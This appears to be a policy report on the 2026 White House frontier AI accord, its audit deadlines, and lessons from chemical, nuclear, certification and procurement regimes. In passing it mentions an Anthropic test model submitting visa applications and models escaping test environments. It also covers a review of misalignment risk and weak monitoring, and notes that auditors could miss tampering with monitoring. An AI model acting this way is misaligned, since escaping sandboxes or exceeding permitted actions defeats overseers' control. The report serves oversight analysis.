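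The idea for an accord came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support for it. Administration officials also helped shape the text. Executives agreed to it over lunch at the White House on 29 September, about a week after the dinner.

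President Trump signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The text fits on one page, and the American Presidency Project, an online archive, has a copy. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

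1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
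4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had previously promised to.

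The design closely resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. But accountants work from detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, so two of them should reach much the same figure, while the accord has no such rules for testing AI models. An auditor could confirm that a company runs its chosen tests every month without asking whether those tests are any good. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

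The accord also contains no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of the four commitments gives one company the right to inspect another.

The government has since taken a more active part. Trump appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported the announcement.

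The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They plan a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks and other incidents. The first case they dealt with involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that they didn't discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

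### What the deadlines cover

On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the accord's first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which has become part of SpaceX.

| What each company has to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
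| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check its compliance | End of January 2027 |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but no date has been set for finishing an audit. They have another month to write the standards for their controls, so an auditor may start work before there are standards to audit against. Because the standards are internal, the six companies could each write different ones. The wording on the board meeting is even weaker, since the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

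Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no deadline for putting the controls fully into practice. Faisal adds that officials haven't defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover, although the accord gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. It is also unsettled who qualifies as an independent auditor. The four layers are supposed to give customers and the public confidence, but the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them.

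A company could meet every deadline without any outsider testing a model. It could move five employees into a new team, sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, publish a roadmap, write a two-page standard in January and hold a board meeting. This might begin serious oversight, but the adoption would still be nominal. It would become substantive once the company published its standard, named its auditor and released enough of the audit to show what the auditor had checked.

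Some supporters treat the accord as an achievement in itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Others are more cautious. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees it as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start".

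Critics object mainly to letting companies supervise themselves. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned whether the companies' intentions match the public's interests. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

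The December meeting gives some support to the view that the accord is a start, since the text had no dates at first and had five about nine weeks later. But Wheeler's criticism applies to the new dates too, because each company still decides what its controls, standards and audits will include. The 2023 commitments left similar gaps, and two years later outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

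### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies, worried about their reputation and new laws, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Their trade association made participation a condition of membership. Members accepted codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but in the early years they assessed their own progress without outside inspection.

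Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using a federal register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier to begin with, and afterwards they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

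A programme can attract the wrong members if nobody checks whether they follow its codes. Suppose joining costs 3 in fees, and is worth 5 to a company with a bad reputation but only 2 to a company with a good one. Without checks, only the company with the bad reputation will join. Now suppose the association expels members that ignore the codes, which makes membership more credible and worth 6 to either company. Following the codes costs 1 for the company with the good reputation and 6 for the company with the bad one. The first would gain 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 by joining and the second would lose 3, so only the company with the good reputation will join. Attracting the wrong members is less of a concern with the September accord, because most of the leading American developers signed it, but the temptation to sign and then do little is the same.

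King and Lenox couldn't assign companies to the programme at random, so their results don't prove that joining made any company worse. In two 2013 studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by roughly two thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave the same way, they will test more diligently for failures that would embarrass them immediately than for slow or widely spread harms.

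The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other operators visits each plant, watches people at work and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but has announced them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses those whose plants rank near the bottom. An insurer jointly owned by the operators requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

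Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the example of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, which had far more influence with the plant closed, and the company's top executives left.

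Observers usually judge INPO a success because American plants became much more reliable after it began. It is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, since the regulator also became stricter and every American operator belonged to INPO, which left no outsiders for comparison. INPO also made serious mistakes. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

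| Condition | Responsible Care, early years | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident at one company hurts them all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties from the group | None in practice | Pressure on executives and boards | None in the accord |
| Inspection by peers | No | Yes | No; each company hires its own auditor |
| Insurers involved | No | Yes | Not in the accord |
| A regulator that can step in | For pollution laws, but not for the codes | Yes, it can close a plant | Partly; the government can restrict a model, but no agency enforces the accord |
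| Members compete for customers | Yes | Mostly not in the 1980s | Yes, intensely |

AI companies share the fear that brought the other two industries together, and the accord's six signatories are a much smaller group than either industry. The government could also step in as something like a regulator. The export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 showed that it can act quickly and do a company serious harm. But a threat like that supports a standard only if companies know what would trigger it. Without anything like the written terms of a nuclear operator's licence, an AI developer can only guess whether missing a deadline in the accord would have any consequences.

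Competition may be harder to deal with than the lack of penalties. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies that could pass approved costs on to their customers, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by showing one in Georgia how to run a reactor safely. An AI company that lets a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model, however, could lose its lead.

Some kinds of peer inspection would give away less. The incidents before the accord mostly involved models getting out of test environments, and a visiting engineer could use an old or public model to check how well a company seals off its tests. According to Faisal, the Frontier Model Forum now handles communication between the companies and the task force, so it could organise the visits. Each company would have a selfish reason to take part, because a model that escapes from a rival's test could end up in its own systems.

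## What does certification add, and when does it mislead?

The September accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors, but an audit helps customers only if they have reason to believe it. A certificate from an independent body is meant to give them that reason, so that they can rely on a test without repeating or even understanding it.

Buyers of AI systems need this help because they can't see much of what they are paying for. A hospital may use a system happily for a month and still not know how often it makes a rare but dangerous mistake. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed, with the example of used cars, how a market can break down when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI. A company that pays for a safety team and thorough tests can't charge more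 for its products, because careless rivals describe theirs in the same words.

Suppose a quarter of suppliers are careful. A buyer would pay 100 for a careful supplier's system and 60 for a careless one's, but can't tell them apart and so offers everyone the average, 70. A careful supplier spends 75 on building and testing its system, so it loses 5 on each sale, while a careless one spends 50 and makes 20. The careful suppliers leave the market, buyers realise that only careless ones remain, and the price falls to 60.

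Careful suppliers could publish their test results, but buyers would have to take those on trust too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that a company which documents its system's faults gives regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it useful material, while a rival that says nothing avoids this risk. They also cite a survey of 56 venture capitalists, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risks as good.

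### When a certificate is worth having

Now suppose a certifier offers to test systems for a fee of 10. A careful supplier passes at the first attempt, sells its system for 100 and makes a profit of 15. A careless supplier would have to spend another 45 on repairs before it could pass. It would lose 5 with the certificate, but makes 10 without it. Only careful suppliers therefore apply, and buyers can use the certificate to distinguish them from careless ones.

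This works because the certificate raises the price by 40, which is more than it costs a careful supplier (10) and less than it costs a careless one (55). Michael Spence described the same condition for university degrees in 1973. Employers can learn something about applicants from their degrees if studying is harder for less able people. Passing the test should be expensive for a careless supplier, but raising the fee doesn't help because both suppliers pay it. A fee of 30 would cost each supplier 20 more and leave the careful one with a loss of 5.

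Suppose the certifier checks only paperwork, which a careless supplier can produce for 5. As long as buyers trust the certificate, the careless supplier makes 35 on each sale, more than twice what a careful one makes. Once every supplier has a certificate and buyers realize that it doesn't distinguish careful suppliers from careless ones, the price falls back to 70. The careful supplier then loses 15 on each sale instead of 5, because it is also paying for a useless test.

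### When the tested company pays

In most industries, the company that wants a certificate chooses the certifier and pays the fee. A certifier that fails a client may lose that client. Suppose the client is worth 100 in future fees, and a scandal over a false certificate would cost the certifier 1,000. Passing a bad product is then profitable on average if the chance of being found out is below 10%.

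Kettle makers pay for their own safety tests, and the system works tolerably well because a dangerous kettle soon starts a fire, and a big testing laboratory has thousands of clients and can lose one without much harm. Credit-rating agencies had larger clients, and their mistakes took longer to show. Banks paid them to rate bundles of home loans, and Moody's gave many bundles its highest rating in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of those, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis. AI evaluators are in a similar position because they have only a few important clients, and a dangerous ability that they miss may not come to light for years.

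When a certificate is easy to get, those who hold it can be less trustworthy than those who don't. In the 2000s, for example, an organisation called TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, using data from automated checks for spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Most sites in both groups were fine, but visitors had reason to be slightly more suspicious of a site with the seal.

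TRUSTe's seal cost a bad site little more than a good one, and bad sites had more need to reassure visitors. Part of the gap between sites with and without the seal may exist because sites that collect personal details are more likely both to want a seal and to send unwanted email. But Edelman also found a gap among complex commercial sites. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements did not have the same problem. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to carry out.

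### An experiment with factory audits

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to get a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half of the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

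Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from finding more honest auditors.

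Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is unusually good evidence that changing how auditors are hired can change what the audited companies do.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. The plants also had reasons to respond that an AI company may lack. The law required audits, and the regulator could close a plant that polluted too much. Checking a chimney again is also easier than checking an AI model again. If two inspectors measure the same smoke and get very different results, one has probably made a mistake or lied. Two AI evaluators might disagree honestly because they used different harnesses, so a recheck would need the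 full logs and settings of the original test.

### Four levels of assurance

AI audits vary so much in depth that a buyer learns very little from the word "audited" alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how thorough an audit was. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of its best-known product can be accurate and still miss a riskier model that only staff use. A company might also loosen a filter or give a model a new tool the week after the audit, which could make the findings outdated.

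| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
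| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, training data, internal messages about safety | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware, sites visited at short notice | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet |

The conclusion an auditor can honestly draw depends on the level of the audit. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might add that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the rules for releasing the model.

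Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. The company could pay for the audit at both levels, but AAL-2 would require auditors to have several sources of income and staff to observe a waiting period when moving between a developer and an auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay, and at AAL-4 someone independent would also select the audit teams. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

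The levels would help most with certificates that are accurate but narrow, like the one for Windows 2000. However, they measure how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards were terrible. If developers start advertising "AAL-2" the way hotels advertise stars, many buyers will mistake it for a safety rating, so the level should always appear next to the auditor's conclusion.

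### Rules for evaluators

AEF-1, published in December 2025, covers the conditions under which an evaluator works. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators. Transluce, itself a non-profit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the group. Under the standard, the tested company must not control the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators choose their own methods and fill in a checklist that discloses conflicts of interest, limits on their access and restrictions on what they may publish.

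Adoption has barely spread beyond the standard's authors. The three early adopters the Forum named in September 2026, METR, SecureBio and Transluce, are all founding members. But they have used the standard in published work, which most signatories of voluntary standards have not done.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists several gaps in the checklist. The question about whether staff work for the tested company or a direct competitor covers only the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. One evaluator on a November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the team could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have revealed more than the checklist required. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests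 over the previous four years.

One more question would easily close that gap. The evaluator's hope of being invited back, which Bak-Coleman also raises, is harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues share this worry, because evaluators depend on developers for access to future models. A disclosure form can't remove that pressure, even if every answer is honest.

### Working inside the company

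In September 2026, several AI companies' chief executives called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. The Forum replied with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which over 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company and have the final say over their reports.
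- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and the company can remove only sensitive details, within a time limit.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unwelcome finding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do similar work.

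OpenAI soon provided a test of these conditions. Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Three days earlier, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* had set out the terms of its agreement, so they can be compared with the letter.

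The six-week pilot was due to start in early December. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review some of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff and any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

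Transluce says this isn't employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar complaints from safety researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four organisations are good choices and the investigations are valuable, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

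The restrictions on publishing are more worrying than the short timetable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be its most capable. OpenAI can also ask for the removal of non-public information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company, in a separate set of principles for its assessors, wants time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, provided readers still learn what the evaluator found before the repair.

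Two of the terms are better than they might have been. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, and Transluce will say publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know about any important refusal.

### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is closer to an ordinary commercial certificate. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies AI agents such as those that answer customers' questions. In 2026 AIUC and the professional body for American accountants began offering the certificate with a SOC 2 examination, which many business customers already demand from software suppliers. Desai calls the offer a promising step.

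In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on whether a company has suitable controls over security and, if the company wishes, over areas such as privacy. The more demanding version also covers whether the controls worked over several months. The accountant might confirm that the company promptly disabled former employees' passwords, but that doesn't show whether a stranger could persuade its AI agent to give them a refund. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter. Quarterly testing is an advantage over a yearly certificate because the model behind an agent may change several times a year.

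However, the company chooses and pays the assessor, and helps decide which systems the examination covers. SOC 2 reports usually go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, so researchers can't compare one with another. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, so it has a reason not to certify an agent that will cause expensive claims, but it has less reason to worry about harm its policies don't cover. A certificate for a customer-service agent also provides little evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

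### Taking the choice away from the company

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose the plan most like the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect a fee from developers that opt in, and assign each one an auditor. Because developers wouldn't choose their auditors, an auditor would no longer risk losing a client by writing a harsh report.

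The cost of audits looks manageable. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, the clearinghouse could buy about 30 audits at $1 million each, which Brundage and colleagues give as a rough minimum for AAL-2. It would also be well placed to order random rechecks.

The clearinghouse's weak point is that joining is voluntary. Factories in Gujarat couldn't avoid an audit, but a developer that expects a bad report could stay out. This would do little harm if most of its rivals had joined, because customers could treat its absence as a warning, but they couldn't infer anything from it if most developers stayed out. Garcia and Siegel Singh also warn that federal agencies are becoming more exposed to partisan influence, and a federal clearinghouse might have the same problem.

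Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund that frontier developers would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Evaluators would then not depend on one client's money, but they could still depend on the industry's goodwill.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
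| AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Usually the company | Usually the company | Limited to moderate | A summary |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Someone else | Someone independent, at AAL-4 | Nearly everything | A summary |
| AEF-1 | The company may, if payment doesn't depend on the result | Usually the company | Whatever the two sides agree, with limits disclosed | The report and its checklist |
| Embedded-evaluator letter | A source that would survive a bad finding | The company, from independent organisations | Like that of senior staff | Findings and evidence, with limited redactions |
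| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI pays for computing | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Some models, tests and documents | Findings on released models, after redactions |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | The company | The company | Enough for the agreed scope | The certificate; the SOC 2 report is usually confidential |
| Clearinghouse | Developers, through a common fee | The clearinghouse | Depends on the rules it adopts | Depends on the rules it adopts |

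### What METR could say about Anthropic

A candid assessment may not fit on a certificate. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). In October, METR published a review of that part of the report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

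METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Anthropic had shown METR some examples left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A certificate might have reduced all this to "low risk", which would be accurate but would leave out the most useful part, why the risk is low. If it is low because the models are limited, the conclusion may no longer hold when Anthropic builds a more capable one. The review also shows why access matters, since nobody outside the company could have judged the monitoring from the public version alone.

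METR still couldn't put a firm number on the risk or rule out problems that Anthropic's tests had missed. No auditor can do that by reading a company's evidence more carefully, because the science of detecting misalignment isn't good enough yet. The review shows that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings about a company it depends on for access. But this is a single case, and a developer that invites criticism may not be typical.

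### Too few evaluators, with too many ties

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. If an AAL-2 audit takes ten people four months, twelve developers that each release four important models a year would need 48 audits, or 160 person-years of work, every year. The audits would cost around $50 million in total, which is small for the companies, but they would occupy more than half of a workforce of 300.

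Demand for evaluators may grow quickly. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The EU's code of practice already expects developers to use independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones, so developers could use a shortage as an excuse to skip the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and often fewer ties to the industry.

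Those ties have become a political problem. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long been concerned about AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers.

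These two complaints are about opposite biases. An evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI may be too lenient, while one who already expects AI to cause a disaster may be too alarmed. Disclosure and waiting periods help with the first problem but do little about the second. Using several evaluators with different views, as the Forum's letter recommends, helps with both but requires even more people. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it.

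Nearly everyone who has proposed a detailed system of AI assurance would benefit from one. Desai's firm sells assessments. Staff of AIUC, METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions (part of a large testing company) helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Forum's members wrote the rules for their own independence. This doesn't make them wrong, and few other people know the subject as well, but it helps to check whether a proposal would burden the people making it. Brundage and colleagues want a body that could fine auditors or take away their accreditation, which would be a real burden. Desai wants minimum qualifications and independent reviews of assessors' work, which would also burden existing firms but might protect them from new competitors.

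### Will buyers care?

A good certificate achieves little if buyers ignore it. Many will choose an AI system for its price and abilities, and a company that already depends on one supplier may stay even if that supplier has no certificate. In the example above, if only a tenth of buyers paid the extra 40 and the rest kept offering 60, certification would bring in an average of 4 more per sale but cost 10, so even careful suppliers would stop applying.

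Experience with older certificates suggests that business customers pay attention to them. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar companies that hadn't. The adopters' sales grew faster, and they were more likely to survive. But the adopters may already have been better run, since the researchers couldn't assign the standard at random.

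ISO 9001 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, certify procedures and don't set a minimum quality for the product, so customers may reward a certificate without asking what it covers. If a purchasing manager only needs a document for the file, they will accept the cheapest certificate, and suppliers will look for the easiest certifier. Suppliers have a reason to get a better certificate when the manager asks which version of the system the assessor tested, what the assessment left out and who chose the assessor.

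## How far can government purchasing spread a standard?

A government can ask AI suppliers hard questions on behalf of hundreds of agencies, while a company that asks them influences only its own contract. Governments also usually publish their requirements, so suppliers that lose one contract know what to improve before the next. They can often set these requirements without a new law. Public buyers mostly use standards in four ways.

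| Method | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Since 2014, bidders for some British government contracts have needed a basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials | Staff need little expertise to apply it | Shuts out good bidders without the certificate, and doesn't reward anyone for exceeding it |
| Points in scoring bids | A tender gives 15% of the marks for test evidence | Rewards better evidence without excluding anyone | Staff have to tell good evidence from bad |
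| Pre-approved list | The US government's list of approved cloud services | One check serves many buyers | Getting onto the list can be slow, and products change afterwards |
| Contract term with retesting | A 2026 US clause for AI purchases | Can catch changes after the sale | Someone has to run the tests, and replacing a supplier midway is expensive |

### How many points change the winner?

Suppose two companies bid to supply a chatbot to a tax office. Company A has tested its system as an evaluation standard requires, and company B has done little testing. On price and features, A scores 80 out of 100 and B scores 88. On test evidence, A scores 90 and B scores 40. If price and features count for 90% of the total and evidence for 10%, B wins by 83.2 to 81. If evidence counts for 15%, A wins by 81.5 to 80.8.

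In general, a bidder that trails by d points on everything else and leads by e points on evidence wins if the weight on evidence is above d / (d + e). Here d is 8 and e is 50, so the weight must be above 8/58, or about 14%. But if the officials can't tell strong evidence from weak and give A 70 and B 60, e falls to 10 and the weight must be above 8/18, or about 44%, which few buyers would accept. Poor marking can therefore cancel the effect of a rule that seems to give evidence a generous weight.

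A weight just large enough to change the winner also gives B little reason to improve by much. At 15%, B could win the contract back by raising its evidence score from 40 to 45, whereas at 30% it would need 72.

Contracts that require retesting after the sale also need to allow for chance variation in scores. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly on average will, by chance, score below 90% on more than four in ten tests of 200 questions. If the contract penalised any score below 90%, the supplier would often pay for a decline that hadn't happened. With a minimum score of 86%, an unchanged model would fail only about 3% of the time.

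### Green buildings in California

The best evidence that public purchasing can influence a private market comes from construction. LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a voluntary standard from the US Green Building Council, a non-profit. It awards points for features such as bicycle racks and efficient water use. In the 2000s, some Californian cities began requiring new municipal buildings to meet a green standard, and about 90% of such rules specified LEED.

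In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) asked whether private developers followed the cities' lead, although the rules didn't apply to them. They compared 26 cities that had adopted a rule by 2008 with 180 that hadn't. They matched the two groups on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and number of solar installations.

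For each year since a city adopted its rule, private developers there registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED than developers in the comparison cities. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30% increase on an average of 7.4 private registrations per city over the eight years they studied. The number of local architects, builders and other professionals who passed the LEED exam rose by about nine a year, or 22%, though this estimate is less certain.

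The effects extended to neighboring cities that had no rule of their own. These cities had about 12% more private registrations and 10% more accredited professionals than a separate set of matched cities. This makes it less likely that the main result came from faster permits for green buildings in the adopting cities.

A second analysis, which followed the same cities before and after the rules, is less convincing. The estimates for the adopting cities were positive but could have been due to chance. The estimates for neighbouring cities were statistically significant, but professionals there were already earning accreditation unusually quickly before the rules took effect.

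Simcoe and Toffel think the rules ended a version of the waiting game, in which developers didn't want to plan LEED buildings until enough architects knew the standard, and architects didn't want to study it until developers asked for it. City governments provided some guaranteed customers. The rules didn't have more effect in cities where people cared more about the environment, which suggests they didn't work mainly by making people aware of LEED. The researchers also estimated that each additional private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city, and that more professionals nearby led to more registrations. A waiting game requires both effects, but they don't prove there was one.

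Government purchasing is probably less able to spread a standard in AI than in construction. Government accounted for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, while frontier developers have huge numbers of private customers. LEED buildings also commanded rents 3 to 5% higher than similar buildings, and the extra design work and paperwork for a typical project cost only about $30,000, far less than a thorough audit of a frontier developer. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where government buys a small share or where adopters gain little directly.

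The effect on suppliers may carry over better to AI. Frontier AI has few independent evaluators, and some people who could become evaluators may be waiting for steady work. A government that paid for evaluations every year would give them a reason to train.

But purchasing can also spread the wrong standard. Simcoe and Toffel worry about lock-in, especially if an industry wrote the standard to head off stricter regulation. They point out that a sharp pass mark may lead suppliers that would otherwise have exceeded it to do just enough to pass. They counted registrations, not energy saved, so their study can't show how much the environment benefited.

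### One assessment for many agencies

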